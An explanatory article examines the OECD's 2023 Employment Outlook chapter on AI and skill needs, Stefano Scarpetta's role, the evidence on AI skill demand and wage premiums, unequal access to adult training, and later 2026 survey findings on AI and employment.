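# Stefano Scarpetta and the OECD on AI, Skill Needs and Training Policy

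## Scarpetta's role and the OECD's 2023 report on AI and work

Stefano Scarpetta is an Italian economist and, since 1 April 2026, Chief Economist of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). He ran its Directorate for Employment, Labour and Social Affairs from 2013 until then. In July 2023 the directorate published the *OECD Employment Outlook 2023*, most of which concerns artificial intelligence (AI) and work. Its fifth chapter examines which skills AI makes more or less valuable and how adult learning (education and training after initial schooling) should change in response.

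The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation with 38 member countries and headquarters in Paris. It collects comparable statistics, sets countries' policies side by side and publishes recommendations, but it cannot pass laws or force governments to change policy. The OECD AI Principles of May 2019 are a formal OECD instrument. Several non-member countries have signed up to them, and the G20 group of large economies drew on them for its own principles a month later. Even so, Broecke (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the labour market*, describes them as "a common aspiration" and considers legislation more enforceable. The training advice in the 2023 report has even less standing. It comes from staff economists, and the OECD (2023) warns that its assessments of countries' labour markets may differ from those of the national authorities.

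The annual Employment Outlook reviews jobs and wages across the member countries, then devotes several chapters to chosen topics and their policy implications. In 2023 the first chapter dealt with labour shortages and inflation, and the other six with AI. The directorate had already focused the 2019 edition on the future of work and reached a cautiously optimistic conclusion. Stijn Broecke, who led the OECD's team on the subject, argues that AI had progressed fast enough to justify a second volume after only four years. He illustrates this with two paragraphs about AI and workers, one written by a human and one by ChatGPT, before telling readers which is which.

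### What Scarpetta wrote and what his staff wrote

Scarpetta joined the OECD in 1991, worked at the World Bank from 2002 to 2006 as labour market adviser and lead economist, and took over the OECD's employment directorate in 2013, according to the OECD's notice of his latest appointment. The OECD says he now heads its Economics Department and acts as the Secretary-General's spokesman on economic issues. He no longer runs the directorate that produced the work on AI and training, though some press coverage from 2026 still gives him the old title.

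Scarpetta did not write the chapter on skills. Julie Lassébie was its lead author, and Broecke edited the volume with Andrea Bassanini. In the acknowledgements, the OECD calls the volume the joint work of the directorate's staff and thanks Scarpetta, as director, along with his deputy and two heads of division, for "extensive comments".

Much of the chapter's evidence comes from separate working papers. The title page of one of them, *The impact of AI on the workplace* (Milanez, 2023), states that Scarpetta authorised its publication. A notice on the next page asks readers not to report OECD working papers as the organisation's official views, since the opinions are the authors' own. Scarpetta's authorisation is not evidence that he holds each view in the paper.

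The programme for *The impact of AI on the workplace*, an OECD event on 27 March 2023, lists Scarpetta as the presenter of the new surveys and case studies. On 11 July he appeared with Mathias Cormann, the OECD's Secretary-General, at the launch of the full report. Their slides for the launch, *OECD Employment Outlook 2023* (Cormann and Scarpetta, 2023), include eight on AI, one of which is about skills. Under the heading "Investing in skills will be important", it charts the share of employers in seven countries who called a lack of skills a barrier to adopting AI. The chart is evidence that employers complain about a lack of skills, but it doesn't show that training would fix the problem.

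Scarpetta's clearest statement in his own name is the editorial that opens the volume, "Beyond the hype on AI – early signs of divides in the labour market". Both The National (2023) and TRENDS MENA's *OECD urges wealthy nations to prepare for ‘AI revolution’ impact* attribute it to him. The editorial (OECD, 2023) begins with the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which Scarpetta calls a revelation, though one that belongs to decades of AI development. He argues that AI use is concentrated in large firms that are still experimenting, and that many of them seem reluctant to replace staff. However, he writes that "the potential for substitution remains significant", which he says raises fears of lower wages and lost jobs. TRENDS MENA also quotes him on the ethical problems of AI at work, including privacy, bias and accountability, and on the need to help workers and employers adapt, "notably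 through training and social dialogue" (talks between employers, unions and often governments).

So his position in 2023 combined a warning about what might come with a finding that little had happened yet. Some of the coverage left out the finding. The Irish Times' *OECD says rich economies on cusp of AI revolution* (2023) opened by saying that the OECD predicted generative AI would trigger a wave of job losses, but the report's chapter on employment is subtitled "No signs of slowing labour demand (yet)".

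### The argument of the skills chapter

Lassébie (2023), in *Skill needs and policies in the age of artificial intelligence*, argues that governments should step in because firms train workers too little or too unevenly. AI takes over some tasks within a job and adds or enlarges others. If a warehouse installs shelves that move themselves, for example, nobody has to walk to them any more, but somebody has to monitor and maintain the system. As tasks change, some skills lose value and others gain it, so workers need training. Firms that adopt AI usually provide some, but many employers still report that missing skills hold adoption back, and older and low-skilled workers take part in training less than others do.

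A reader can accept that AI alters tasks and skills and still doubt the conclusion, because a shortage of skills does not by itself show that firms train too little. Firms may be offering too little pay to attract people who already have the skills, or schools and universities may not be teaching them adequately. Lassébie writes that public intervention would be warranted if market failures kept firms from providing the right amount of training, but acknowledges that whether they do "still needs to be proved".

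### The evidence and its dates

Five kinds of data feed the chapter, and they answer rather different questions.

Job-posting data are large collections of online job advertisements that researchers search for the skills employers request. Lassébie rates them as more detailed and timely than annual surveys or consultations with experts, but possibly less representative, less stable over time and less accurate about what a job requires. They also miss much of the use of AI. An insurer that buys a finished AI product, for example, doesn't need to advertise for people who could build one. The advertisements are therefore a reasonable guide to demand for the specialised skills needed to build and maintain AI systems, but they reveal little about other people who work with AI. Workers with these specialised skills make up at most 0.3% of employment on average across OECD countries, according to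 the estimate in chapter 4 of the report, OECD's *Artificial intelligence, job quality and inclusiveness*.

To learn what happens inside firms, the directorate commissioned two surveys, one of employers and one of workers. *The impact of AI on the workplace*, by Lane, Williams and Broecke, reports the results. The surveys covered 2,053 firms and 5,334 workers in finance and manufacturing in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling firm telephoned managers at companies with 20 or more employees and questioned workers online, through panels of people who answer surveys for payment. The OECD weighted employers' answers by country and firm size, and workers' answers by age, education, gender and country.

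The chapter often cites the survey's figures because no other source it uses has answers from both employers and workers in several countries to the same questions about AI. However, the directorate picked finance and manufacturing because AI was more common there than elsewhere, so the percentages do not describe whole economies. The online panels leave out people without internet access. The answers are perceptions, and the only workers surveyed were those who still had jobs after their firm adopted AI, which excludes anyone who had lost a job to it. Some questions also went only to a subset of respondents. For instance, only employers who had said that AI had changed their skill needs were asked how they had met the new ones.

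For the case studies, research teams in eight countries (the same seven plus Japan) held 325 interviews with workers, managers, personnel staff, developers and worker representatives at 90 firms that had brought in AI. Unlike percentages, the interviews can show how and why a job changed, but they cannot show how common the change is. Each team chose how to find firms, often through its own contacts, and recruitment was so hard that the OECD let some teams add firms in energy and logistics. Participants included Axa, Siemens and Toyota. A company whose AI project had failed or led to mass redundancies would have had less reason to take part, so Milanez presents the findings as examples of how change happens rather than a definitive picture.

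To study who gets trained, Lassébie uses two older and much broader sources. Labour force surveys are the official household surveys behind employment statistics, and the European one records whether people took part in any education or training in the previous four weeks. The Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) is the OECD's international test of adults' literacy, numeracy and problem-solving, and its interviewers also ask about training. Both allow comparisons by age and schooling across many countries. Neither training measure is specific to AI, so a safety briefing can count the same as a course in machine learning.

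The main limitation of the two AI surveys is their timing. The polling firm conducted them between mid-January and mid-February 2022, more than nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Respondents were mostly describing tools that their employer had installed for a particular purpose, such as fraud detection and data analytics in finance, or production and maintenance in manufacturing. Lassébie discusses ChatGPT at some length and suggests that the effect on skill needs may prove larger than the evidence to date implied, but the survey percentages in the chapter predate ChatGPT. Across member countries with data, the share of businesses using AI rose from around 7% in 2021 to 20% in 2025, and the OECD thinks general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot probably drove the increase. A second round of the surveys followed in 2026, in 14 countries.

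### AI exposure and automation risk

The report uses two similar-sounding measures, AI exposure and automation risk, and occupations often score high on one and low on the other. AI exposure is the overlap between an occupation's tasks and what AI can in theory do. Automation risk is the likelihood that technology of any kind, including robots, can take over most of an occupation's tasks.

The exposure measure in chapter 3, the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and jobs*, comes from the economists Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans. They combined records of progress in AI applications, online raters' judgments of how closely each application related to each human ability, and a US government database of occupations showing how much each job depends on those abilities. A high score means that AI has advanced in areas the job draws on, but it does not show whether AI will help the worker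 or replace them. The chapter relies for automation risk on a study by Lassébie and Glenda Quintini, who asked AI researchers in 2021 to rate how far technology could replicate about 100 skills and abilities.

An occupation's exposure to AI can differ greatly from its risk of automation. Managers are among the most exposed, since their work relies on abilities such as ordering information, where AI had made the most progress. They are also among the least likely to see their jobs automated, because the job also requires skills that the experts thought machines could not supply. Broecke lists complex problem-solving, high-level management and social interaction. Farm labourers have very low exposure to AI but a high risk of automation.

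Both measures are old. The exposure scores are based on AI progress between 2010 and 2015. Several teams re-estimated exposure for language models in early 2023 and still found that well-paid occupations with highly educated workers were the most exposed, although the OECD notes that nobody had yet checked those estimates against outside data. The list of things machines cannot do is less reliable because it depends on what experts believed in 2021, and AI has since improved most at complex problem-solving.

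The report's best-known figure is that 27% of employment is in the occupations at highest risk of automation. The figure describes employment in 2019, covers robotics and other technologies as well as AI, and is not a forecast of jobs that AI will eliminate. Which workers get priority for training depends on the measure used. Exposure to AI is a reason to prioritise managers and professionals, who have to learn to work with it. Using automation risk instead shifts the priority towards low-skilled workers (in OECD training statistics, those who did not complete upper secondary school), some of whom may need a different occupation. Lassébie wants training for both groups, on grounds of efficiency for the first and equity for the second.

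## Which skills AI makes more and less valuable

Governments that want to train people for AI need some idea of which skills employers will pay for. Lassébie's chapter relies mostly on job-posting data to identify these skills for people who build AI systems. For the far larger number who only use AI, it relies on the OECD's surveys and interviews, which provide weaker evidence.

### How advertisements become a measure of demand

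Several of the studies below use data from Lightcast, a company that collects job advertisements from job boards, company career pages and other sites. *Supporting Information for Complement or Substitute*, the appendix to a study of about 10 million US advertisements, puts the number of websites at more than 65,000. Software then searches each advertisement for terms on a list of skills, some of which count as AI skills, such as "machine learning" or the programming tool TensorFlow. Researchers decide how many of these AI terms an advertisement must contain to count as an AI job. They then divide the number of AI jobs by the number of all advertisements in the same country and year to get the AI share of job advertisements.

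The measured share of AI jobs can vary a good deal with the rule for counting advertisements. Stanford University's annual AI Index counts any advertisement that lists at least one AI skill, according to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026). *Emerging trends in AI skill demand across 14 OECD countries* (Borgonovi, Calvino, Criscuolo and colleagues, 2023) requires either one skill specific to AI or two generic AI skills. If 10 out of 1,000 advertisements list a specific AI skill and another 15 list only a single generic one, the AI Index's rule gives a share of 2.5% and the OECD paper's rule gives 1%.

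The list of terms used to identify AI job advertisements also changes. In *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Lightcast describes adding 24 skills, including "agentic AI", or systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A longer list matches more advertisements even if employers want the same people as before.

Demand has still grown, though from a very low base. Lassébie cites Alekseeva and colleagues (2021), who found that US demand for specialised AI skills grew fourfold between 2010 and 2019, fastest in the final three years. The share of job advertisements mentioning computer skills was stable over the same period, which suggests that employers weren't just listing more skills of every kind.

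Borgonovi and colleagues found that AI jobs' share of advertisements rose by an average of 33% between 2019 and 2022 but stayed below 1% in all 14 countries. According to the team's VoxEU summary, *Tracking skills behind AI boom*, the United States had the highest share in 2022, at 0.84%, after a rise of about 22%. That rise equals roughly 15 more AI jobs in every 10,000 advertisements. Spain's share rose by 155% from a low starting point, while Sweden's and Austria's did not change.

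The latest annual shares of job advertisements that ask for AI skills are for 2025, and Our World in Data expects the next update in April 2027. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts them at 4.69% in Singapore, 2.56% in the United States, 1.93% in the United Kingdom and 1.13% in Germany. The counting rules differ from those used for 2022, so the American share has not necessarily tripled since then. Delaporte and Liepmann's *Old Skills for new technologies* cites an International Monetary Fund study with higher figures for a year earlier: around 4% in the United States, 3% in Great Britain and 2% in Germany. In all of these studies, demand is rising, but the great majority of advertisements do not ask for AI skills.

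Jobs that require AI skills are also concentrated in certain sectors and companies. In the United States, 13.2% of job advertisements in the information sector listed AI skills in 2025, compared with 0.46% in administrative support and waste management. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that only about one company in 20 had any advertisement mentioning AI in late 2025. One percent of companies posted almost 90% of these advertisements.

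Job advertisements do not show whether employers filled the posts, and they leave out firms that trained their existing staff instead. Occupations with high turnover are also overrepresented in the data relative to their share of employment.

### The pay premium for specialised AI skills

Alekseeva and colleagues found that job advertisements requesting AI skills offered 11% higher pay than others from the same firm. The premium was 5% among advertisements from the same firm with the same job title.

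Suppose a bank offers an average of $60,000 in job advertisements that don't mention AI skills. With an 11% premium, it offers an average of $66,600 in those that do. But the bank may ask for machine learning often when it hires quantitative analysts, whom it would pay more anyway, and rarely when it hires branch staff. Now suppose it advertises two credit analyst jobs and asks for AI skills in only one. If it offers $60,000 for the job without AI skills, a 5% premium means it offers $63,000 for the other. The remaining $3,600 of the original gap is associated with job title rather than AI skills.

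Even the $3,000 isn't a good estimate of what a credit analyst would gain from a course in machine learning. Two posts with the same title can differ in seniority, and the employer may also want other scarce skills. The comparison also leaves out advertisements that don't state a salary. But someone who used the new skills to move into a better-paid job title could gain more than 5%.

Later estimates are higher. *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages, job quality* (2026), a World Economic Forum article by an Oxford researcher, reports an advertised premium of 23% across more than 10 million UK job postings. Delaporte and Liepmann give 17.6% for the United Arab Emirates. These estimates cover different countries and use different comparisons, so they don't show that the premium has doubled or tripled since Alekseeva's study.

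The Oxford researcher attributes the premium to a global shortage of AI skills. Green and Lamby (2023), in *The supply, demand and characteristics of the AI workforce across OECD countries*, found less sign of a shortage. People with these skills earned a lot, but on average their wages had grown no faster than those in other occupations. If employers were competing for too few candidates, wages should have grown faster, as they did in Austria, Belgium, Denmark and Finland. Lassébie cautions that employers may compete through bonuses and company shares, which hourly wage data can miss. The study also came out in February 2023, too early to reflect hiring after ChatGPT.

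### The AI workforce

Green and Lamby use the term AI workforce for people with enough statistics, computer science and machine learning to develop and maintain AI systems. Labour force surveys record people's occupations but not these skills, so Green and Lamby measured how often job advertisements in each occupation asked for AI skills, then weighted the result by the number of people employed in it. For example, if 10% of advertisements for software developers request AI skills and developers make up 2% of employment, they add 0.2 percentage points to the AI workforce's estimated share of employment. The method assumes that people already in an occupation have AI skills as often as employers now request them, so the estimate will be too high where employers are advertising for skills that their current staff lack.

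The result for 2019 was 0.34% of the workforce on average across 24 OECD countries and 0.37% in the United States, according to *US ranks 10th among OECD countries in share of employees* (2023), a commentary from the American think tank ITIF. The OECD's *Individuals need a wide range of skills to thrive in digital societies* puts the share at "about 1%" and says it has almost tripled in less than a decade. It cites the same paper, so the higher number should not count as new evidence of growth. The 0.34% figure is safer to quote because it comes with a year and a set of countries.

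Over 60% of the AI workforce have a degree or other tertiary qualification. Fewer than 40% are women, compared with more than half of all employed people with that level of education. In the European countries studied, almost half are in the top fifth of earners. Bahar (2025), in slides for a conference keynote, puts the share of women at under 10%, but only among data scientists and machine learning experts. Green and Lamby's AI workforce also includes actuaries, database professionals and managers of computing departments. Their occupation-based method probably overstates women's share if women in those occupations do less of the AI work than men.

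### Building AI and using it

Lassébie summarises the skills that AI makes more important in two lists, one for people who develop and maintain AI systems and one for people who work with them.

| Type of skill | To build and maintain AI | To use AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI knowledge | Machine learning, particular types of model, specialist software | Basic principles of machine learning |
| Data and digital skills | Data analysis, Python programming, cloud computing | Operating a computer or smartphone |
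| Other cognitive skills | Creative problem-solving | Analysis, problem-solving, critical thinking, judgement |
| Skills useful in many jobs | Social skills, management | Creativity, communication, teamwork, multitasking |

AI users need very little technical skill. Lassébie cites a 2018 survey by Bessen and colleagues in which 10% of firms required users to have expert coding or data skills, 59% required general familiarity with computers, and the rest required no special skills. Developers told the OECD's interviewers that using their products took no more digital skill than using a smartphone. Most workers therefore need AI literacy, meaning enough knowledge to use AI, judge its output and know its limits, rather than the ability to build it.

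The bottom half of the table lists complementary skills, which are supposed to gain value alongside AI. For builders, the evidence is that employers often request these skills in advertisements for AI jobs. This partly reflects how employers write advertisements, since they ask for communication in nearly every kind of job. But Borgonovi and colleagues found that employers also asked for leadership, management, innovation and problem-solving more often for AI jobs than for other jobs.

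In *Artificial intelligence and the changing demand for skills in the labour market*, Green (2024) sorted job advertisements by the occupation's exposure to AI, because the advertisements give little indication of who will use it. An occupation counted as highly exposed if its score was at least one standard deviation above the average. About a third of vacancies across ten OECD countries in 2021–22 were in such occupations. Employers requested at least one management skill in 72% of these vacancies and at least one business-process skill, such as budgeting, administration or customer support, in 67%. They requested social, emotional or digital skills in more than half.

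None of this shows that AI raised demand for the skills. Highly exposed occupations include managers and business professionals, and employers wanted project management and budgeting from them long before they had AI. The exposure score also doesn't measure whether the employer uses AI. Green did find that the share of these vacancies requesting at least one emotional, cognitive or digital skill rose by 8 percentage points over time, but remote work or other new software could also have caused that.

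To get closer to cause and effect, Green followed the same establishments over time and compared them by their exposure to AI, arguing that differences in exposure were plausibly independent of other changes in hiring. This analysis gave the opposite result, with demand for the skills beginning to fall in the most exposed establishments. It is a better test of AI's effect than the 72% and 67% figures, and it casts doubt on the idea that complementary skills are a safe investment for everyone.

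Other studies of employers point in a similar direction but are not conclusive. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and colleagues, 2022) found that US establishments whose work suited AI posted more AI vacancies after 2010 while cutting their hiring for other positions. *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms* (2026), by the Luxembourg research institute LISER, covers more than 75 million vacancies in Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg between 2018 and 2023. Employers increasingly wanted judgement and leadership together with AI and data skills, which supports Lassébie's list of skills for people who build AI. But exposure to AI appeared to make the mix of skills within jobs narrower and more technical, which fits less well with her view that workers in many occupations will need a broad range of skills.

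### Why many employers saw no change

In the 2022 OECD survey, 57% of finance employers and 48% of manufacturing employers that had adopted AI said it had not changed their skill needs. Yet 51% of AI users in finance and 45% in manufacturing said AI had made some of their own skills less valuable. Among workers who said AI had automated some of their tasks, the figures were 56% in finance and 51% in manufacturing.

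These answers can all be true, because a worker can stop needing one skill without needing a new one. At a Canadian manufacturer in the OECD's case studies, workers used to measure and cut glass for tiles by hand. A robot now does this work, and the workers load the material and watch the machine. Their cutting skills have lost value, but an employer might reasonably say the job requires no new skills. Most of the skills that became redundant in the case studies were manual.

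The interviews suggest several other reasons for the lack of change. Some AI tools barely affected anyone's tasks, or only changed the order and importance of existing ones. Some required new digital skills so basic that managers did not think them worth mentioning. A few manufacturers maintained the old skills in a small group of workers in case the system failed. In finance, AI often took over the simple cases and left staff with the complicated ones, so firms relied more on expertise they already had.

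Lassébie also points out that firms with the right skills are most able to adopt AI. A company whose staff could not work with it may never have installed it, so it would not be counted among the adopters. The 57% and 48% therefore probably understate how much skill needs will change for firms that adopt later.

The survey answers are also less precise than the percentages make them look. In finance, 55% of adopters said AI had increased the importance of highly educated workers, but 57% reported no change in skill needs, so at least 12% must have given both answers. These adopters may not think of education as a skill need, or they may have meant that AI affects whom they would hire next, not what current staff must know. *The employment impact of AI*, a newer OECD brief from the 2026 surveys, covers employment, hiring and job security, so it does not resolve the question.

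### Skills that machines were not supposed to have

The experts who rated skills for Lassébie and Quintini in 2021 thought AI and robotics had made important progress in fine arts, manual and finger dexterity, written and spoken expression, comprehension, scheduling and giving advice. Analytical skills, problem-solving, social skills and management remained harder to automate.

The experts were right about language, but problem-solving and analysis are no longer safe skills. By late 2026, AI systems can solve advanced mathematical problems and complete long programming tasks with little help. The OECD's view of exposure has also changed. In *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026), some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems, and others to robotics and machine vision. Social skills and management have held up better, partly because employers still need someone to deal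 with staff and take responsibility for decisions, however good the software's advice is.

Lassébie also cites a 2023 OECD study in which experts judged that AI could answer around 80% of the questions on the PIAAC literacy test and predicted that it would manage the whole test by 2026. The easiest questions involve finding a fact in a short text, and the hardest involve working through longer texts to put together an answer. Language models now do both routinely, so the forecast looks right in substance, but confirming it would require giving a model the actual test.

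Even a perfect score wouldn't make reading worthless to workers. Delaporte and Liepmann, economists at the International Labour Organization, argue that people need critical thinking and knowledge of their own field to catch an AI tool's mistakes. That is a plausible account of what good use of AI requires, but employers may settle for less checking, or find that a few experts can do it for everyone.

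In an OECD survey published in 2025 and summarised in the OECD's *AI and skills*, small firms said that generative AI had made some skills more important, including analysing and interpreting data. The question was about workers in their industry, and firms that didn't use generative AI answered it too. However, among users that had a skills gap, nearly 40% said the technology helped to make up for it. AI was partly substituting for the missing skill at those firms, which should make that skill less scarce.

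Early signs also suggest that managers may need less empathy. The OECD surveyed managers in Germany, France, Italy and Spain whose firms use algorithmic management, which is software that helps to direct or monitor staff. About 20% said it reduced managers' need for empathy, and 12% said it increased it. Most chose neither, and those who saw a reduction were describing their own job, not what they look for in recruits. The OECD advises caution, but the result is a reason to question any training plan that treats social skills as certain to gain value. The most recent data in the brief date from late 2024.

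### How skills translate into pay

If complementary skills are becoming more valuable, workers who have them should earn more. Lassébie, Navarro-Palau and Tusz tested this in the skills chapter of the OECD's *Employment Outlook 2026*, using the 2022–23 round of PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills. Among people with similar schooling and backgrounds, those who score one standard deviation (58 points) higher in numeracy earn 11% more per hour. Among people in similar occupations, the difference falls to about 7%. A good part of the reward comes from getting into better-paid occupations, as with the AI premium in job advertisements.

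Workers who co-operate more with others earn about 6% more, and those with more freedom over how they do their tasks earn about 1% more. Numeracy is also associated with a larger pay gain in jobs that offer both co-operation and freedom. This supports Lassébie's earlier claim that technical and social skills work best together, but doesn't show that AI is the reason. PIAAC interviewed each person once, so the researchers couldn't see whether anyone's pay rose after they learned something, and well-paid jobs may simply involve more co-operation. Most of the period studied was also before firms made much use of generative AI.

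Employers do not always pay more for skills that are important to a job. Delaporte and Liepmann note that social and emotional skills bring a substantial wage premium in business services but none for care workers, who rely on them the most.

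## Who receives training and who misses out

Employers that need new skills after adopting AI usually train the people they already have. In the 2022 OECD survey, among employers whose skill needs had changed, 64% in finance and 71% in manufacturing said they had retrained or upskilled staff. This was the most common response, although 53% bought services from outside companies.

Lassébie presents the shares of firms that retrained staff, 64% in finance and 71% in manufacturing, as shares of all firms that had adopted AI. But the survey did not ask this question of the 57% of adopters in finance and 48% in manufacturing that saw no change in their skill needs. So at most about 28% of all adopters in finance and 37% in manufacturing retrained staff because of new skill needs.

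Workers reported more training than this, with over half of AI users saying their company had provided or paid for training so they could work with AI. A firm may show its staff how to use a new tool without thinking its skill needs have changed. Also, a large firm that trains everyone counts as one employer but many workers.

The survey had no question about what the training covered. In the OECD's case studies, Milanez found that when a tool was simple to use, firms typically ran a webinar, presentation or workshop on its basic functions. Only a few large firms had programmes ambitious enough to prepare people for a different occupation, and some trained their own AI specialists. A short introduction may be enough for an insurance clerk to use a new fraud detection system, but it won't do much for one whose job the system replaces.

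Trained workers were more likely to say that AI had improved their working conditions and pay, but also more likely to worry about losing their jobs. Lassébie suggests that training may teach people how much AI could automate, or that worried people may be more eager to get training. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also cannot establish that training led to the reported improvements, because firms that train their staff may treat them better in other ways.

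### How large the gaps are

Lassébie measures the education gap with the 2021 European labour force survey. Across the EU, low-skilled workers were 8 percentage points less likely than workers with more schooling to have taken part in education or training in the previous four weeks. The gap ranged from 2 points in Hungary to 19 in Switzerland, which is outside the EU and so not included in the average. The comparison covers only employed people aged 25 to 54, so it leaves out the unemployed and nearly all of the older workers whom Lassébie also wants to prioritise.

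Her figure for the age gap is from 2015, when people aged 54 and over were about 22 percentage points less likely to take part in adult learning than those aged 25 to 53. Many people in that older group have since retired. *Skills Outlook 2025* (OECD, 2025) still lists age among the characteristics strongly associated with literacy, numeracy and problem-solving. It uses the 2023 round of PIAAC, which covered 31 countries and economies, and its acknowledgements name Scarpetta as one of four officials who provided "strategic oversight".

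In the 2023 round, 54% of adults with a tertiary qualification had taken part in training, compared with 19% of the least educated.

| Data | Groups compared | Period covered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| European labour force survey, 2021 | Low-skilled and other workers aged 25–54 | Four weeks | 8 points |
| PIAAC, 2015 | Adults aged 54 and over and those aged 25–53 | 12 months | 22 points |
| PIAAC, 2023 | Tertiary-educated and least educated adults | 12 months | 35 points |

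The education gap looks four times as large in 2023 as in 2021 because PIAAC asks about a whole year rather than four weeks, so it picks up more training and leaves room for a bigger gap. If everyone in a group had the same chance of training in any four-week period, whatever they did before, a yearly rate of 54% would mean about 6% over four weeks, and 19% would mean just under 2%. The same behaviour would therefore produce a gap of 35 points over a year but about 4 points over four weeks. In practice some people take long courses or train repeatedly, which would make the four-week gap larger than 4 points, but still well below 35.

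The 35-point gap also compares the top and bottom of the education scale, leaving out the middle. The 8-point gap compares the bottom with everyone else, which usually gives a smaller number.

Tertiary-educated adults were 2.8 times as likely to train as the least educated. The gap looks smaller when the ratio is based on people who missed out. They made up 81% of the least educated and 46% of the tertiary-educated, a ratio of less than two.

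Comparing countries by percentage-point gaps can be particularly misleading. The training gap between better-educated and low-skilled workers is 2 points in Hungary and 19 points in Switzerland. In a hypothetical example, a 2-point gap could mean that 5% of better-educated workers and 3% of low-skilled workers train in a given month, while a 19-point gap could mean that 30% and 11% do. The country with the larger gap would then train its low-skilled workers at nearly four times the rate of the other. A government deciding where to act should look first at how many low-skilled people train at all, and then at the gap.

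### Why low-skilled and older workers train less

Earlier OECD research, which Lassébie cites, gives several reasons why low-skilled adults train less. They lack time and money, may not meet a course's entry requirements, and are less willing to train. Employers are also less inclined to train them.

These causes are hard to separate. A cleaner who shows no interest in a course may know that it won't lead to better pay, or that her employer won't give her time off. Lassébie also notes that low-skilled workers are often reluctant to tell employers what training they need, and a manager could easily mistake this for a lack of interest. Low willingness is therefore a weak reason to give up on training low-skilled workers.

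Older workers' weaker digital skills are much better documented than their attitudes to AI. They scored lower in earlier PIAAC tests of problem-solving with computers, so they may struggle from the start in a course that assumes confidence with software. People interviewed for the case studies described older colleagues as sceptical and worried about AI, but Milanez does not report any older workers saying this themselves. Lassébie acknowledges that the descriptions may reflect bias. Managers who share that bias may offer older staff less training, then see their low participation as confirming it.

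### Equity for some, efficiency for others

Highly skilled workers are the most exposed to AI, while low-skilled workers face the highest automation risk. Lassébie gives a different reason for training each group.

She supports training low-skilled workers for reasons of equity. They still hold a disproportionate share of the jobs that machines could take over, partly because older technologies such as industrial robots remain in use and AI is improving them. They are also the least likely to get the training that would help them move to an occupation at lower risk of automation. She adds older workers to this group because they have weaker digital skills and train less. She notes that the case for training low-skilled workers isn't specific to AI.

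For managers and other highly skilled workers, her reason is efficiency. In 2023 exposure to AI seemed to be creating new tasks for them rather than destroying their jobs, and firms would gain more from AI if these workers could use it well. Managers matter most in this argument because they decide which tasks to hand over to AI and how to reorganise the rest. One German firm in the case studies expected even the managers planning its AI projects to know at least the basics of how the technology works.

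The evidence for the efficiency argument is weaker. Lassébie cites research showing that misconceptions about AI are widespread, and infers that managers share them because she sees no reason to think they are different. She also thinks most highly skilled workers probably already have many of the necessary skills. Even if training them is worthwhile, their employers have an obvious reason to pay for it, and she accepts that the case for public funding is less clear for them than for low-skilled workers.

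The two groups also need different kinds of training. A manager might learn enough from a few short courses, but a warehouse worker moving to a new occupation could need months of training and an income in the meantime. Firms usually provide brief introductions, which are much closer to what the manager needs.

### What the 2026 surveys found

The OECD repeated its AI surveys in 2026 with over 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers, about four times as many as in 2022, and covered more sectors. The brief on the results refers to 14 countries, but the OECD's page about the surveys lists 13, including two that took part only in the worker survey. France and Canada, which were in the first round, are not on the list. Differences between the 2022 and 2026 results may therefore reflect changes in who was surveyed as well as changes at work.

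The OECD published the brief in December 2026 and found no widespread job losses from AI. Few firms said AI had played a major role in staff cuts, but the risk appeared larger for early-career workers, low-skilled workers and people at large employers.

Kommersant's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026), a Russian newspaper article on the preliminary results, reports that 39% of employers using AI had increased their staff over the previous year and 11% had cut it, compared with cuts at 12% of other employers. Among firms that linked their cuts to AI, 47% said beginners had been hit harder than experienced staff. This is a warning sign about entry-level jobs, but the firms reporting it make up at most about 5% of employers using AI, since only 11% of those employers had cut staff for any reason.

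According to Kommersant, 38% of these firms made their cuts only by pausing hiring, 28% only by laying people off, and 31% by doing both. So more than two-thirds paused hiring, which mostly hurts people who don't yet work there. People a firm never hires can't attend its workshops and won't appear in a survey of its workers.

Payroll data from Denmark show a similar pattern. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) followed firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen behind its trend by 11% more than at firms without AI. The firms had hired fewer people rather than laying off more, especially in exposed occupations. However, the whole effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time equivalent staff, whereas the OECD's brief found more risk at large employers.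 The Danish study measures employment better but covers only one country, so it is too early to say which size of firm is riskier for workers.

Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026) reports that senior employment at firms adopting AI rose by 6.7% over five years while junior employment fell by 3%. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) presents a model that could explain this split. In the model, AI can make a firm more productive, which raises its demand for workers in general, but it can also take over tasks that one type of worker used to do.

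All these effects are still small for the economy as a whole. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

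### Whether the focus on older workers still fits

Young people are finding it harder to get work, but it is not clear how much of this is due to AI. *From resilience to risk* (OECD, 2026), the opening chapter of the *Employment Outlook 2026*, reports that the gap between recent graduates' unemployment rate and the overall rate was already growing before the pandemic and has kept growing in every economy studied. Firms began using language models intensively between mid-2023 and early 2024. If the models were the main cause, the gap should have started to grow faster around then, but it didn't. The trend in US job advertisements for junior roles in occupations exposed to AI didn't change at that point either.

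The OECD calls this conclusion preliminary. It estimates when firms began using language models partly from their hiring of AI specialists on LinkedIn, which could miss firms that only bought chatbot subscriptions. Economy-wide averages could also hide serious losses in a few occupations, such as junior programming.

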